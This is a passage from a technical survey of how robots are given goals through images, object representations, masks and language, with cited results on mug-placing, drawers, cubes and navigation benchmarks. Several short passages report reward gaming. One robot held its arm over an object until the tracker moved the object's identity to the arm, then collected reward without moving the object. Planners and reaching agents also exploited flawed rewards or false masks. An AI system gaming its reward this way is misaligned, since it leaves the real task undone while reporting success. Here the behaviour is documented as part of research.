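The most direct approach is to list the irrelevant changes and apply them to the training images. A designer who wants the encoder to ignore light makes a brighter or darker copy of each image and trains the encoder to give both versions the same embedding. An encoder could do this perfectly by giving every image in the world the same embedding, so contrastive methods also push different images apart. For an image x, its altered copy x⁺ and other images x₁, x₂ and so on, a typical training penalty is

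−log [ exp(e(x)·e(x⁺)) / (exp(e(x)·e(x⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(e(x)·e(xⱼ))) ]

where e(x)·e(x⁺) is large when the two embeddings point the same way. The penalty is small when x is close to its own copy and far from everything else.

The encoder learns to ignore the alterations on the list. But the second half of the penalty encourages it to store anything else that helps tell images apart, such as which side the sugar bowl is on. A list can also remove too much. Random crops, a common alteration, shift the whole picture, and an encoder that ignores shifts no longer records where the mug is. This doesn't hurt mug recognition, but it makes the encoder useless for a goal image that shows where the mug should go.

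### Predicting only the difference from the goal

*Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) uses the goal image in place of a list. Its world model takes the current image and the goal image s_g, and learns to predict only the difference that will remain after the next action, s_g − s_{t+1}, whereas a world model ordinarily learns to predict the whole next image. Pixels that already match the goal contribute zero. If the user took the mug photo in the same kitchen on the same evening, the lamp, the bowl and the wallpaper all cancel, which leaves the 50 pixels where the mug is and where it should be.

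A model that is wrong about most things can still be good enough for planning. Let c₁ be the true cost of the best plan and cᵢ the true cost of some other plan. Nair, Savarese and Finn prove that the planner's choice costs at most ε more than the best plan if the model's error is below ε on the best plan and below (cᵢ − c₁) − ε on every plan that is worse by more than ε. Say the cost is the mug's final distance from the coaster and ε is 2 cm. If a plan leaves the mug 30 cm further away than the best plan does, the model can be wrong about it by almost 28 cm and the planner will still reject it.

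In simulation, a robot moved at random for 2,000 episodes, and the last frames of stretches of that movement served as training goals. The robot then received goal images for four tasks with blocks and a door. Over 200 trials per task, the method beat the alternatives by 10 to 20 percentage points on three of the four. Its predictions were the worst of all the models tested when averaged over 1,000 random action sequences, but by far the best on the ten sequences that came closest to the goal.

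The subtraction works only if the goal image matches the scene in everything except what the task changes. In training it does, because both images come from the same recording. A goal photo taken in brighter light differs from the scene in every pixel, and those differences can outweigh the one made by the misplaced mug. Nair, Savarese and Finn acknowledge that their model would still learn to predict changing light and moving distractors, and expect a person would have to indicate which kinds of variation matter.

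A model that ignores objects can also miss damage to them. When a plan knocked the other blocks around, the model did not predict that they would move. A robot planning with such a model might not foresee its arm sweeping the sugar bowl off the table.

### Distance as actions or time

Light from the window changes without any help from the robot, which offers another way to pick it out. Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks*, trained an encoder to keep what the robot's actions affect. They start from the observation that any sequence of actions, however aimless, is a correct way to reach the image it ended in. The system takes the first image, the last image and the actions between them from a recording of random movement. It encodes both images, plans a route from one embedding to the other, and adjusts its networks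 to minimize

−log p(a₁, …, a_T | first image, last image),

so that the planned actions match the ones the robot took. The planner produces a range of action sequences, since many movements can end in the same place. Features that no action affects don't help to recover the actions, so the training doesn't favour storing them. Afterwards Yu and colleagues keep only the encoder and reward the robot for getting close to the goal image's embedding.

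Yu and colleagues compared their embedding with an autoencoder and with an inverse model, which predicts the actions from a pair of images. In a simulated task of bending a rope into a shape, the robot could earn almost the full reward under either alternative by putting its gripper where the goal image showed it, without touching the rope. With Yu and colleagues' embedding, the distance to the goal fell only when the rope took the right shape. They also tested a real arm, using about a day of random movement as training data. With their method, the arm pushed a stuffed animal to its goal, while with the inverse model it pushed the toy halfway across the table at best. Each method had three test runs.

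Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, learned a distance from a large collection of videos of people. The videos contain no record of actions, so the distance measures time. Let D(o, g) be the distance between the embeddings of a frame o and a later frame g. The training pushes it towards

D(o, g) = 1 + γD(o′, g),

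where o′ is the next frame, γ is slightly below 1, and D is zero at the goal. D therefore counts the steps left until g, with each further step adding a little less. Given a goal image, the robot gets a reward for every step that shortens the distance.

This reward, with no training on robot data, let a planner solve about 30% of a set of simulated tasks, and about 45% with more computation. Other pretrained encoders did worse with more computation, because the planner found ways to score well without doing the task.

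Time is a looser criterion than action for deciding what an encoder should ignore. The first and last frames of a clip usually show the same room in the same light, so training barely constrains how far apart the encoder places a noon frame and a dusk frame. If the sun sets during a clip, the fading light helps predict how much time is left, so the encoder does better by storing it.

### Merging states with the same rewards and futures

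Bisimulation, an idea from the 1980s, discards features according to a reward. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the definition. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both, and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. A softer version measures how far two states are from this. If actions have predictable results, it is

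d(s₁, s₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ d(s₁′, s₂′),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the policy's next action and s₁′ and s₂′ are the states that follow.

Suppose the reward is 1 when the mug is on the coaster and 0 otherwise. Two kitchens that differ only in the lamp then give the same rewards now and at every later step, so d = 0, and an encoder trained to reproduce d gives them the same encoding. It ignores the lamp even though the robot could switch it on. The user would want this, but the reward already specifies which features matter, and a goal image doesn't come with a reward.

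Hansen-Estruch and colleagues therefore apply the idea to pairs of a state and a goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal state. The encoder then ignores what already matches the goal photo and keeps what the robot would have to change. For example, one pair might have the mug off the coaster but the lamp already matching the photo, while in another pair neither matches. If each mismatch takes one action to fix, the reward comes after one action in the first pair and after two in the second. Their first rewards are 1 and 0, so d is at least 1 and the encoder keeps the pairs apart. But it merges a pair in which the lamp is on in both scene and photo with one in which the lamp is off in both.

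They tested it on a simulated arm that had to move a drawer to the position shown in a goal image. In a second setting, the arm had to either move a drawer or press a button. The drawers varied in colour, place and orientation, with up to four unrelated objects around them. Some conditions added a real video playing in the background. The table gives average success rates over five training runs.

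| Encoder | Drawer | Drawer, video background | Button and drawer | Button and drawer, video background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned bisimulation | 53.3% | 44.8% | 44.0% | 32.2% |
| Autoencoder | 46.3% | 26.1% | 52.2% | 11.5% |
| Contrastive, with altered copies (CURL) | 25.9% | 28.3% | 38.2% | 19.8% |
| Altered copies only (RAD) | 24.5% | 20.7% | 15.9% | 10.8% |
| None (raw pixels) | 48.3% | 25.6% | 11.7% | 13.6% |

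The autoencoder did much worse with the video playing, as expected of a method that stores whatever takes up most of the image. Training on altered copies helped little, perhaps because the usual alterations, such as crops, don't replace the background. Bisimulation did best with the video playing, but it still failed more often than it succeeded.

*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) compares actions instead of rewards. Two state-goal pairs count as similar if the recorded actions towards their goals are similar. The motivating example is a robot that learned to move a kettle while the microwave door was closed, and should move it in the same way when the door is open. The robot could close the door, so ignoring it goes further than ignoring only what the robot can't affect. But the method learns how to carry out a skill,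 and something else still has to decide that a goal image is about the kettle and not the door. The experiments use mazes with new layouts and don't test the kitchen example.

### Describing a goal by the distances to it

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, replace the goal with a list of how many steps it takes to get there from every other state:

φ(g) = [d(s₁, g), d(s₂, g), …, d(s_K, g)]

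They prove that this list of distances is enough to act optimally, since the robot can always pick the action leading to the state with the smallest distance. They also prove that two pictures of the same underlying state get the same list, whatever noise the camera adds. The second proof defines reaching a goal as matching its underlying state, so noise can't affect the distances by definition. No one can write out the list for real images, so in practice two networks learn embeddings ψ(s) and φ(g) whose product ψ(s)·φ(g) approximates a function of the distance. The policy then receives φ(g).

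On 13 simulated tasks in which the robot reads positions directly, Park and colleagues' method had an average success rate of 41%, compared with 34% for the unprocessed goal. Value-implicit training scored 9%, or 30% with a different learning algorithm, but it was used here to supply the policy's goal input, whereas Ma and colleagues use it to supply a reward. On seven tasks in which the robot works from images, Park and colleagues' method was best or tied for best on five. In a large maze, for example, it scored 40% against 26%.

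It scored zero on two image-based puzzles, where a policy given the raw goal image scored 22% and 65%. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to the policy's design. A policy that receives the raw current and goal images can compare them from its first layer, while an encoded goal enters later. The raw-image policy also scored zero when its goal entered late.

They also added random noise to the goals in three tasks, and the distance-based code held up better than the unprocessed goal. Random noise is an easier test than a lamp, because the robot could not cause the noise.

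In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested how much the distances contribute by computing exact distances in simulated mazes and giving them to the policy in place of the learned ones. The exact distances did clearly better in two of nine comparisons and clearly worse in one. For a four-legged robot in a large maze, success was 30.0% with exact distances, 32.2% with learned ones, 31.9% with a fixed set of random numbers for each cell of the maze, and 15.7% with the unprocessed goal.

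The random code contains no distances, but it reflects a decision about what is relevant, since it depends only on the cell the goal is in and omits the position of the robot's legs. This may explain much of its advantage over the unprocessed goal. Applying the same random code to the robot's position instead of the goal's more than doubled success, so the goal was not the main bottleneck. These mazes have no images or distractors, so the results don't show how any encoder would treat an irrelevant object such as a lamp.

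### What the robot can change and what the user cares about

A feature is control-relevant if the robot's actions can change it or if the robot needs it to choose its actions. It is user-relevant if it affects whether the user is satisfied. Methods that learn from actions, or from steps to a complete goal state, select for control-relevant features. The two often coincide, but a feature can be control-relevant without being user-relevant, and vice versa.

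| Feature | Can the robot change it? | Does the user care? |
|---|---|---|
| The mug's place | Yes | Yes |
| The lamp and the sugar bowl | Yes | No |
| Light from the window | No | No |
| The "ready" light on a coffee machine the robot can't operate | No | Yes |

An encoder that keeps only what actions affect will keep the lamp and the bowl. It will drop the window light, as it should, but also the "ready" light, which the robot may need to wait for.

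Suppose the mug is in the sink, the lamp is off and the bowl is on the right, and the robot needs one step to make each match the photo. The distance to the photo is 3, and the distance to what the user wants is 1. A robot that minimizes distance to the photo gets as much credit for switching on the lamp as for moving the mug. This is better than the pixel reward, which gave the lamp more weight than the mug, but switching on the lamp should earn no credit.

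One of Yu and colleagues' experiments shows this. A simulated arm had to push a target object to its goal position on a table that also held a distractor. With their embedding, the robot learned to push both objects to their positions in the goal image. They present this as a success, and it is one if the user wants the whole image reproduced, but if the user wanted only the target moved, the robot would have moved the distractor unnecessarily.

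### Why more robot data cannot settle it

Suppose Ana and Ben send the robot the same photo of the mug. Ana cares only about the mug, while Ben also wants the lamp on so that he can read. The robot has already trained its encoder on data D, a huge store of its own random movements. Neither user had any influence on those movements, so

P(D | Ana's goal) = P(D | Ben's goal).

By Bayes' rule, the data does not change the odds between the two goals. The encoder also gives the photo the same embedding no matter who sends it. Even with ten times as much data, it would be wrong for Ana if it kept the lamp and for Ben if it dropped it.

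Data of this kind can still rule out some possible goals. Once the robot has learned that no action changes the window light, it can assume that the user isn't asking for a particular light, which cuts the sixteen goal sets to eight. An encoder that keeps every controllable feature then picks the one of these in which the mug, the lamp and the bowl must all match, although the data contains no evidence for that choice.

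### Replies to the objection

Matching everything the robot can control is a reasonable default when the extra steps take little effort and the photo is recent. A kitchen that matches the photo on mug, lamp and bowl satisfies all eight kinds of user. But if the photo is old, the robot spends time undoing changes the user has made since, and it fails the "do no harm" test.

Another reply is that videos of people, unlike a robot's random movements, reflect what people want. Someone putting a mug on a coaster seldom rearranges the sugar bowl, so a system with enough clips could learn what people usually treat as part of a task. This would give the robot a better prior. If most people are like Ana, that prior helps with Ana but makes the robot more likely to get Ben wrong. Ma and colleagues' training doesn't use this information directly. It takes everything in the last frame of any clip as the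 goal, without separating what the person meant to change from what else changed.

A before-and-after pair of photos gives the robot evidence about the particular user. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues train a second embedding ψ, of single images, so that

ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s, g),

where φ(s, g) is the embedding of the pair. The robot can then take an example pair from one scene and apply the same change in another, without ever seeing a goal image for the scene in front of it. If the lamp is on in both example photos, the change doesn't include the lamp. In the button-and-drawer setting, with example pairs from scenes that looked different, their robot succeeded 40.3% of the time, and 30.3% with the video background. The next best encoders managed 28.0% and 14.5%.

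This works for Ana as long as she changes only the mug between the two photos, but it fails for Ben if the lamp was already on when he took his first photo.

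## Does describing the goal by objects remove the ambiguity?

Ana only wants the mug moved, but an encoder that compresses her whole photo into one list of numbers gives her no way to single it out. Object-centric representations instead give each object its own short list, with some numbers for its position and others for its appearance. Ana's photo yields one list each for the mug, the coaster, the lamp and the sugar bowl. The wallpaper and most of the evening light go into a separate description of the background, which the robot can discard.

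A goal described by objects can set a condition on one object, such as where the mug should be, and leave the others free. The error in the mug's position no longer depends on how many pixels the mug covers, so a change in lighting can't outweigh it unless the robot fails to recognize the mug.

An autoencoder can learn to produce these lists without labels. *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (Haramati, Daniel and Tamar, 2024) used one that rebuilds each object as a separate patch at its recorded position, trained on images collected while a robot arm moved at random.

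### Finding the mug in both pictures

Before the robot can score the mug's place, it has to find the mug in its own camera view. The lists come in no fixed order, so the third object in the photo may be the first in the view. Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations*, match objects by appearance and then score them by position. If the goal object has place p_g and appearance a_g, the robot picks the visible object k whose appearance a_k is closest to a_g. The reward is

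r = −‖p_k − p_g‖ if ‖a_k − a_g‖ < α, and r = −c otherwise.

The threshold α limits how different the two appearances may be. The fixed penalty c applies when nothing in view looks enough like the goal object, which discourages the robot from losing sight of it.

The robot uses appearance only to find the object, so a user can't make appearance part of the goal. If a dirty mug looks enough like the clean one in the photo, the robot gets the full reward for putting the dirty mug on the coaster.

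Zadaianchuk and colleagues first relied on a tracker inside their network to give each object an identity and maintain it from frame to frame. The robot learned to hold its arm directly above an object until the tracker transferred the object's identity to the arm. It then moved the arm to the goal position and collected the reward without moving the object, so they switched to matching by appearance.

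To practise, the robot picks an object it can see and tries to move it to a random new position. Given a real goal image, it works through the detected objects one at a time and skips those already in place.

In simulated tests with three and four pucks, a standard learner that received every true position in a single list failed to rearrange any of the pucks. The object-by-object learner could rearrange them when given the same information. It also did much better than two autoencoder-based methods when working from images with two pucks in random starting places, though much worse than a learner that had the true positions. A robot trained with two pucks did about as well with one puck as a robot trained with one.

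### Look-alikes and hidden objects

The pucks had different colours, and their appearances fell into clearly separate groups. A kitchen with two identical white mugs is harder. Suppose one mug is 10 cm from the goal position and the other is 50 cm away. Both look almost equally similar to the mug in the photo, so a slight change in shading can switch the match from one to the other. The reward then jumps between −10 and −50 even though the robot has done nothing.

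Haramati and colleagues' policy takes in all the objects from the goal image and the scene and learns how they relate, without an explicit matching step. It still confused colours when cubes had colours that were new to the image network. The network treated these as the nearest colour it knew, so brown became green and orange became yellow. Two cubes could then appear to be the same colour, or one cube could appear as different colours in the goal image and the scene. Success fell from 92% with the training colours to 55%.

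Hidden objects can also make it harder to measure how close a scene is to the goal. To train from images alone, Haramati and colleagues used a reward that pairs each object in one image with its closest match in the other and averages the distances between the pairs. With two cubes, a policy trained on this reward succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 97% for one trained on the true distances. With three cubes, the rates were 58% and 92%. They attribute the gap to noise in the object lists and to cubes hiding one another, which becomes more likely as cubes are added.

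Objects that look alike can also make the goal itself ambiguous. In one test, the goal image showed one cube in each of three colours, but the scene contained four of each. The robot gathered all four cubes of each colour around the matching goal position. This is impressive for a policy trained with three cubes, but a user who wanted only one red cube at the red goal position, and the other three left alone, could have sent the same image.

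### More objects than in training

The next table shows how an agent trained on three cubes did with other numbers of cubes, over 400 trials each.

| Cubes in the scene | Trials with every cube in place | Average share of cubes in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 96% | 98% |
| 3 | 84% | 94% |
| 4 | 72% | 91% |
| 5 | 57% | 88% |
| 6 | 40% | 83% |

Much of the drop in the middle column comes from requiring every cube to be in place at once. If each of six cubes had an independent 83% chance of being in place, all six would be in place about a third of the time. Skill with individual cubes declined much more slowly. But the agent first needed practice with several objects. When given two cubes, an agent trained on only one left the worse-placed cube about eleven times as far from its goal as the agent trained on three did.

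A goal image, such as an old photo of a kitchen, can also show objects that are missing from the scene. Haramati and colleagues found that their agent ignored cubes that appeared only in the goal image and moved the others to their places, but they show this only in videos and report no success rates for it.

Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025, *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*) randomized colours, shapes and backgrounds and added distractors. They report that representations of the whole image tended to fail in complex scenes, and that an object-centric method helped.

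### Marking the target with a mask

A more direct way to specify an object is to mark it in the camera image with a mask, a black-and-white image of the same size in which the target's pixels are white. Like a sketch, a mask leaves out whatever the user doesn't care about.

Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, add a mask marking the target to every camera image the robot receives and update it at each step. They made masks from the target's true position in a simulator, with a colour filter that picks out a coloured sticker, or with a pretrained object detector that draws a box around the target. The two detectors they used, Detic and Grounding DINO, can find kinds of object they were never specifically trained to detect.

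The mask also supplies the reward. If it fills a fraction f of the image, the reward is

R = 2/(1 + e^(−10f)) − 1.

The reward is 0.05 when the target fills 1% of the image, 0.46 when it fills 10%, and 0.99 when it fills half. The camera is on the robot, so the target grows in the image as the robot approaches. When the target is small in the image, the reward is about five times the fraction it fills, which gives the robot a clearer signal from far away. Like the simplest goal-image reward, this one counts pixels, but it counts only the target's, so turning on the lamp adds no reward.

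In simulation, two kinds of robot arm learned to reach a target among three to five everyday objects. Each trained on 15 objects, with 5 more held back for testing. Agents given a mask of the target came within 10 cm of it in 99.9% of trials, with both familiar and new objects. Agents given the target's true 3D position did so in about 99%. Agents given a close-up photo of the target, an embedding of its name or a numerical code learned poorly.

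The comparison with the photo favors the mask, which already marks the target in the agent's view, whereas the agent with the photo had to learn to recognize it. In these tests the masks apparently came from the simulator, which has the position of every object.

With a reward that counted the mask only when it lay between the gripper's fingers, 9 of 11 training runs learned to pick up objects more than 90% of the time. With the true position and a reward for getting closer, 2 of 11 runs reached that rate. In the failed runs, the arm hovered near the object without grasping it.

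Results on real robots depended heavily on the detector. Shahriar and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a real arm with masks from Grounding DINO. The arm reached familiar objects in 96% of 25 trials, and each of two sets of new objects in 92%. A trial counted as a success if the arm ended within 15 cm of the target, and the average distance on one of the new sets was 13 cm.

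A second arm learned from scratch in the real world to reach four objects. It learned within 60,000 steps using masks from Detic, and could then follow a plastic banana that someone moved with a stick. It failed with Grounding DINO because the detector often marked things that weren't the target, and the robot pursued the reward from those false masks. The learner in 2020 had exploited its tracker's errors in a similar way.

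*ROCKET-2* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) lets the user mask an object in a picture taken from a different viewpoint than the robot's and choose an action, such as "approach" or "use". Ana could mark the mug in a photo taken from the doorway while the robot stands at the sink.

Cai and colleagues tested their agent in Minecraft, a video game with an open 3D world, and trained it on recordings of people playing. Software found the moments when a player acted on an object and marked that object in the preceding frames. Any frame that showed the object could serve as the goal view. Copying the players' actions was not enough when the goal view differed greatly from the agent's own, so the researchers also trained the agent to predict where the object is in its view and whether it is visible. An agent that predicts its target is hidden can keep looking instead of going to a similar object.

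Their benchmark penalizes such substitutions. In one task, the agent must kill a sheep in the right-hand pen, and killing one in the left-hand pen counts as a failure. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) gives the goal in the same form and trains on tasks generated with random terrain, distances, targets and camera views.

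### A photo of one particular object

The two sheep look the same, and only their surroundings distinguish them. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (Krantz, Lee and colleagues, 2022) sets a similar problem for robots searching an unfamiliar building. In earlier versions of the task, the goal image showed the view through the robot's own camera from a random spot, and the robot had to reach that spot. The image might show only a wall. In the new version, the photo shows one object, and the robot has to stop close to it at a place from which it can be seen. If the photo shows a bed, stopping beside a different bed is a failure.

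The photo's camera is independent of the robot's. The robot's camera is 1.31 m above the floor and has a 58-degree field of view, while the photos are taken from heights of 0.8 to 1.5 m with fields of view between 60 and 120 degrees. The robot may therefore be unable to reproduce a photo exactly.

Krantz and colleagues also set two conditions for an acceptable photo. It must show more than 70% of the object's observable surface. The object must also fill more than a certain fraction of the frame,

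c_f > 0.0232 × A + 0.02,

where A is the object's observable surface area. With areas in square metres, an object of 1 m² must fill about 4% of the frame and one of 8 m² about 21%. Of 5,347 objects in the training buildings, 3,667 had at least one acceptable photo. The average chair had 17 out of 178 candidates, so a casual snapshot would often fail.

These conditions ensure that the robot can see which object in the photo is the goal, but they don't rule out another one like it elsewhere in the building. A photo of one of four identical dining chairs can meet them. Krantz and colleagues note that something as generic as a toilet can only be identified by what is around it. The robot shouldn't try to reproduce the background, but the background may be its only evidence about which object the user means, and a method that discards it before matching loses that evidence.

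An early network, trained on 3.5 billion steps of experience, learned the training buildings but succeeded at the task only 5.5% of the time in new ones. *VLingNav* (2026) reports 60.8% success on the same benchmark, just above the 60.2% of UniGoal, an earlier system that pairs up small distinctive points in the two pictures. *VLingNav* has no separate matching step and takes much more direct routes than UniGoal.

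Those figures don't show how many of the remaining failures are matching errors. *CLOSER* (2026), which tests robots searching for a type of object, distinguishes between stopping at the wrong object, rejecting the right one, and never finding it. A benchmark that uses goal photos could do the same.

### What the user still has to decide

Splitting a scene into objects doesn't shorten the list of possible goals. If the mug, the coaster, the lamp and the bowl each have a place and an appearance, and each of the six pairs has one relation, the scene has 14 features and 2^14, or 16,384, possible subsets of them. If the user marks the mug and the goal concerns only the mug, five features remain, with 32 possible subsets: its place, its appearance and its relation to each of the other three objects.

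The methods differ in who makes that choice and in what counts as success.

| Form of goal | Who chooses the object | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Every object in a goal image | Nobody; the robot takes all it detects | Each object is at its photographed place |
| Goal image with a filter for objects of interest | A person who labels objects in 20 images before training | Those objects are at their photographed places |
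| Mask from a detector | Whoever names the target | The gripper is near the target, or has lifted it |
| Mask drawn by the user | The user | The chosen action is done to the object |
| Photo of one object | The photographer, by framing it | The robot is close to the object |

Haramati and colleagues used the filter in the second row to exclude the robot's arm from their image-based reward. Labelling took them five minutes. The same filter applies to every goal, so one that excluded lamps would work for Ana but not for Ben.

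Masks let each user choose an object, but they don't describe its final state. A box around the mug doesn't show that it belongs on the coaster, or even that the robot should hold it by the handle, a limit that Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge. *AnySlot* (2026) marks the destination instead, turning an instruction into a blue sphere drawn at the target spot in each camera view. The system fixes that spot at the start, so the sphere wouldn't move if someone later moved the coaster.

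Relations between objects also affect the order in which the robot should place them. Zadaianchuk and colleagues assume that the robot can handle each object independently, but a mug put down first gets in the way of the coaster that belongs under it. Haramati and colleagues compared this one-at-a-time method with their own, which takes the other objects into account, on goals in which three cubes touch. When both methods were given the true positions, theirs succeeded 96% of the time and the one-at-a-time method succeeded 72% of the time.

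Marking an object also leaves open whether the user wants that one or any of its kind. In *HM3D-M3* (2026), a benchmark for teams of searching robots, the form of the goal shows which is meant. The goals in one run are a yellow suitcase shown in a photo, a "printer" given only as a category, and a green chair described as being beside the coffee bar. The robots must find the suitcase in the photo, but any printer will do, which a photo of a printer would not have made clear.

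## What do words add to a goal image?

Words let a user name only the features that matter, but they tend to be vague about layout. A photo shows the exact layout along with everything else in view, relevant or not. Researchers have therefore tried several ways of giving a robot both.

### Adding a sentence to the mug photo

The mug photo fits 48 goal sets if the robot also considers the inside of the mug. Now the user adds "put a clean mug on the coaster". The mug's position must be in S, which halves the count, and the inside must be clean, which divides it by three. Eight goal sets remain, one for each combination of lamp, bowl and window light that the user might also care about.

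The robot can narrow these down further if it treats the user's silence as evidence. Ana, who cares only about the mug, would write this sentence. Ben, who also wants the lamp on, might write it too if he forgot the lamp or thought the photo made it obvious. If the robot starts with even odds that the lamp matters, and nine in ten users who want it on would mention it, silence lowers the probability to 0.1/1.1, or 9%. If only half of them would mention it, the probability falls only to 33%. The photo gives no such evidence, because the lamp appears in it whether or not the user cares.

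The sentence also places the mug relative to the coaster, so if someone has moved the coaster, the robot should put the mug wherever the coaster is now. But "on the coaster" doesn't specify which of two coasters the user means, where on the coaster the mug goes or which way the handle points. The photo shows all three, though not whether the user cares about the handle. Sundaresan and colleagues' test with ambiguous instructions suggested that words alone do badly when layout matters.

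### Matching words and pictures in one embedding

One way to connect words and goal images is to train encoders that give an instruction and a picture of its result similar embeddings, so that a robot can score how well a scene matches either. CLIP, a network trained on web images and their captions, already does this to some extent. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) tested how well CLIP and two image-only networks could specify tasks without any training on robot tasks.

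They compared two scores. Let ψ be the encoder, X₀ and X_t the robot's first and current views, and G₀ and G_f the user's descriptions, in pictures or words, of the starting and finished states. The first score is the similarity between ψ(X_t) and ψ(G_f). The second is the similarity between the changes, ψ(X_t) − ψ(X₀) and ψ(G_f) − ψ(G₀), so a lamp that is on in both the starting and finished pictures mostly cancels out, as it does in Hansen-Estruch and colleagues' example pairs. The second score worked better for both pictures and words.

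The system searched recorded images for ones that met a goal, such as an open microwave. Each goal was a photo from the robot's own simulated kitchen, a photo from the internet, a hand drawing or a phrase. The system did 14 times as well as random guessing, though this ratio depends on how rare successes were in the recordings. *LIV* (2023) trained an encoder for a similar purpose and tested whether it could score new videos of people and robots against goals given as images or words.

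In *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (GRIF), Myers, He and colleagues (2023) use a shared embedding to make up for a shortage of labelled data. They had about 7,000 robot recordings with written instructions and 47,000 without. A policy that takes goal images can train on all of these recordings, but one that takes instructions can train only on the labelled ones. GRIF has one encoder, f, for instructions and another, h, for pairs of a starting image s₀ and a goal image g. A single policy takes the output of either encoder, so the unlabelled recordings also improve how well it follows instructions.

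GRIF uses a contrastive penalty like the one for altered copies of an image. The penalty is small when f(ℓ), the embedding of an instruction ℓ, points in the same direction as h(s₀, g), the embedding of the first image s₀ and the goal image g from the same recording, and in a different direction from the embeddings of other recordings. h takes both images because instructions usually describe a change. For example, "Move the metal pan to the left" describes only how the finished scene differs from the first one.

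In *Goal representations for instruction following*, He and Myers (2023) explain that the encoders at first learned to match instructions to scenes regardless of the task, because the objects in view were often enough to find the right match. The team then took up to half of the non-matching examples from the same scene, so the encoders had to distinguish between different tasks with the same objects.

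Myers and colleagues tested 15 instructions in three toy kitchen scenes with a real robot arm. GRIF did significantly better than every alternative on eight instructions and about as well as the best alternative on the other seven. It put a bell pepper in a pan in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 3 of 10 for the next best method. A policy trained only on the labelled recordings failed every task. A version of GRIF that matched instructions to the goal image without the starting image also failed almost completely.

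A shared embedding lets a policy take either a sentence or a photo as its goal, but the policy still receives only one of them. It therefore can't tell Ana's photo from Ben's, or her sentence from an identical one of his.

Sharing an embedding can also reduce precision. Myers and colleagues want the alignment to stop the policy from relying on features that only one kind of input contains. The exact spot on the coaster is such a feature, because it appears in the photo but not in the sentence.

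### Giving the policy both at once

In *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, Yu and Mooney (2023) give the policy both a demonstration and an instruction, in training and in use. Their system, DeL-TaCo, reduces each demonstration to its first and last frames, so its input is before and after images plus a sentence.

Each training step takes 16 tasks. For task i, let zᵢ be the embedding of the demonstration and wᵢ that of the instruction. The contrastive part of the loss for that task is

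−log [ exp(zᵢ·wᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·wⱼ/β) ]

where j runs over the 16 tasks and β, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss separates right matches from wrong ones. It is small when a demonstration is closer to its own instruction than to the other fifteen. The total loss is ten times this term plus −log π(a | s, zᵢ, wᵢ), which is small when the policy gives a high probability to the recorded action a.

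The policy receives the camera image, the robot's joint and gripper positions, and both embeddings. The demonstration's embedding adjusts the layers that process the camera image, while the instruction's embedding enters afterwards, alongside the joint positions. An earlier method, BC-Z, trained each demonstration's embedding to match its instruction's embedding. Yu and Mooney object that this makes one of the two inputs redundant. When they used a similar loss in their own system, success fell from 19.9% to 12.2%.

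They tested the system on 300 simulated pick-and-place tasks. Each scene has three objects and two containers, and where possible the wrong objects match the right one in colour or shape. If a demonstration shows a cup going into a red container at the front left, the robot can't tell whether the container has to be red, at the front or on the left. The instruction specifies which. The instruction may also name the object with a word the robot didn't see in training, in which case the demonstration shows what the word refers to.

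The table gives success rates on new tasks. In the last column, the scene contains two identical objects, and the instruction doesn't specify which one to move.

| Input to the policy | New objects, colours and shapes | New colours and shapes only | Two identical objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 10.4% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Demonstration only | 14.6% | 17.0% | 22.7% |
| Both | 19.9% | 26.3% | 26.7% |

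These rates are low partly because the robot often mishandles objects. Even a policy trained directly on the test tasks reached only 47.9% in the first setting. If that policy always chose the right object and container and failed only at handling them, a robot with the same skill that chose at random would succeed about 8% of the time. The combined input is well above that, and the instruction alone is barely above it. The rates are also somewhat inflated for every method, because Yu and Mooney averaged the results from the ten points in training at which success on the test tasks was highest.

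The researchers gave the demonstration-only policy extra training on the test tasks to find out how many demonstrations a sentence replaces. With 25 more demonstrations per task, its success rate reached 17.4%. With 50 more per task, or around 5,000 in total, it reached 20.0%, about the same as DeL-TaCo with one demonstration and one sentence. However, the tasks were designed so that a demonstration leaves the container ambiguous, and the robot had already been trained on all six words for containers. A sentence would probably replace fewer demonstrations in tasks where a demonstration is less ambiguous.

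### When one picture fits several tasks

In Yu and Mooney's tasks, a robot could in principle work out which features define the container from several varied demonstrations. But some different tasks end in the same image, so more goal images wouldn't help. *FoAM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that puts an object into a closed locker with several layers. The final image shows a shut locker whichever layer holds the object. The paper's block tasks have the same problem, because picking up a yellow block and passing it to the other arm both end with the block out of view.

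Liu and colleagues compared policies with different inputs on 82 simulated tasks, training on 50 demonstrations per task. They also tested four tasks with block colours that did not appear in training. The row for words shows the better of two policies that take only instructions.

| Input to the policy | Block tasks | Locker tasks | Two-armed tasks | New block colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 71% | 32% | 33% | 0% |
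| Goal image | 39% | 23% | 45% | 45% |
| Both | 81% | 51% | 36% | 11% |
| Both, with foresight training | 91% | 85% | 86% | 66% |

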